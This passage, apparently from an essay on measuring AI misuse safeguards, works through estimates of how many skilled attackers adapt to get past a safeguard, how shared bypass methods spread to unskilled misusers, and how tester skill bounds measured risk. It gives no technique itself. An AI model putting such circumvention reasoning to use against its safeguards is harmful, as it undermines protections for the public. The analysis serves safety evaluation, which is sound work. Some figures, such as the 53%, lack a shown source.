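| Adaptive bound with sharing | All of the skilled adapt, half of the unskilled copy them all year | 29% |

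Readers who disagree with the estimate that 25% of skilled misusers adapt can substitute their own. Each additional ten percentage points lowers the estimated risk reduction by 4.5 points. If the company had published only the 87% reduction, outsiders could not tell whether it came from a strong safeguard or an optimistic view of attackers.

The company should also describe the testers' skill, time and knowledge of the safeguard, because these affect whether the measured risk is an upper or a lower bound on the real risk. Clymer and colleagues use testers who are better than the novices they represent, so the measured risk should be higher than the real one. A company may not be able to hire testers who are better than skilled attackers. If 90% of its testers get through, the safeguard is at least that weak against people like them, but more capable attackers might succeed more often. The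 53% is then the most protection the company can claim against attackers at least as good as its testers.

Many decisions don't require a precise estimate of how many attackers adapt. Suppose the company has decided not to release the model if it expects more than 500 units of harm. Without sharing, the expected harm is 39 units plus 8.8 for each percentage point of skilled misusers who adapt, so it reaches 500 when about 52% of them adapt. The company only has to judge whether more or less than half will adapt, and it can publish the 52% figure so that others can judge too. With sharing, far fewer skilled misusers have to adapt for the harm to reach the limit. If half of the unskilled misusers copy a working method, they alone do 484.5 units of harm, and the total exceeds 500 even if the only skilled misuser who adapts is the one who published the method.
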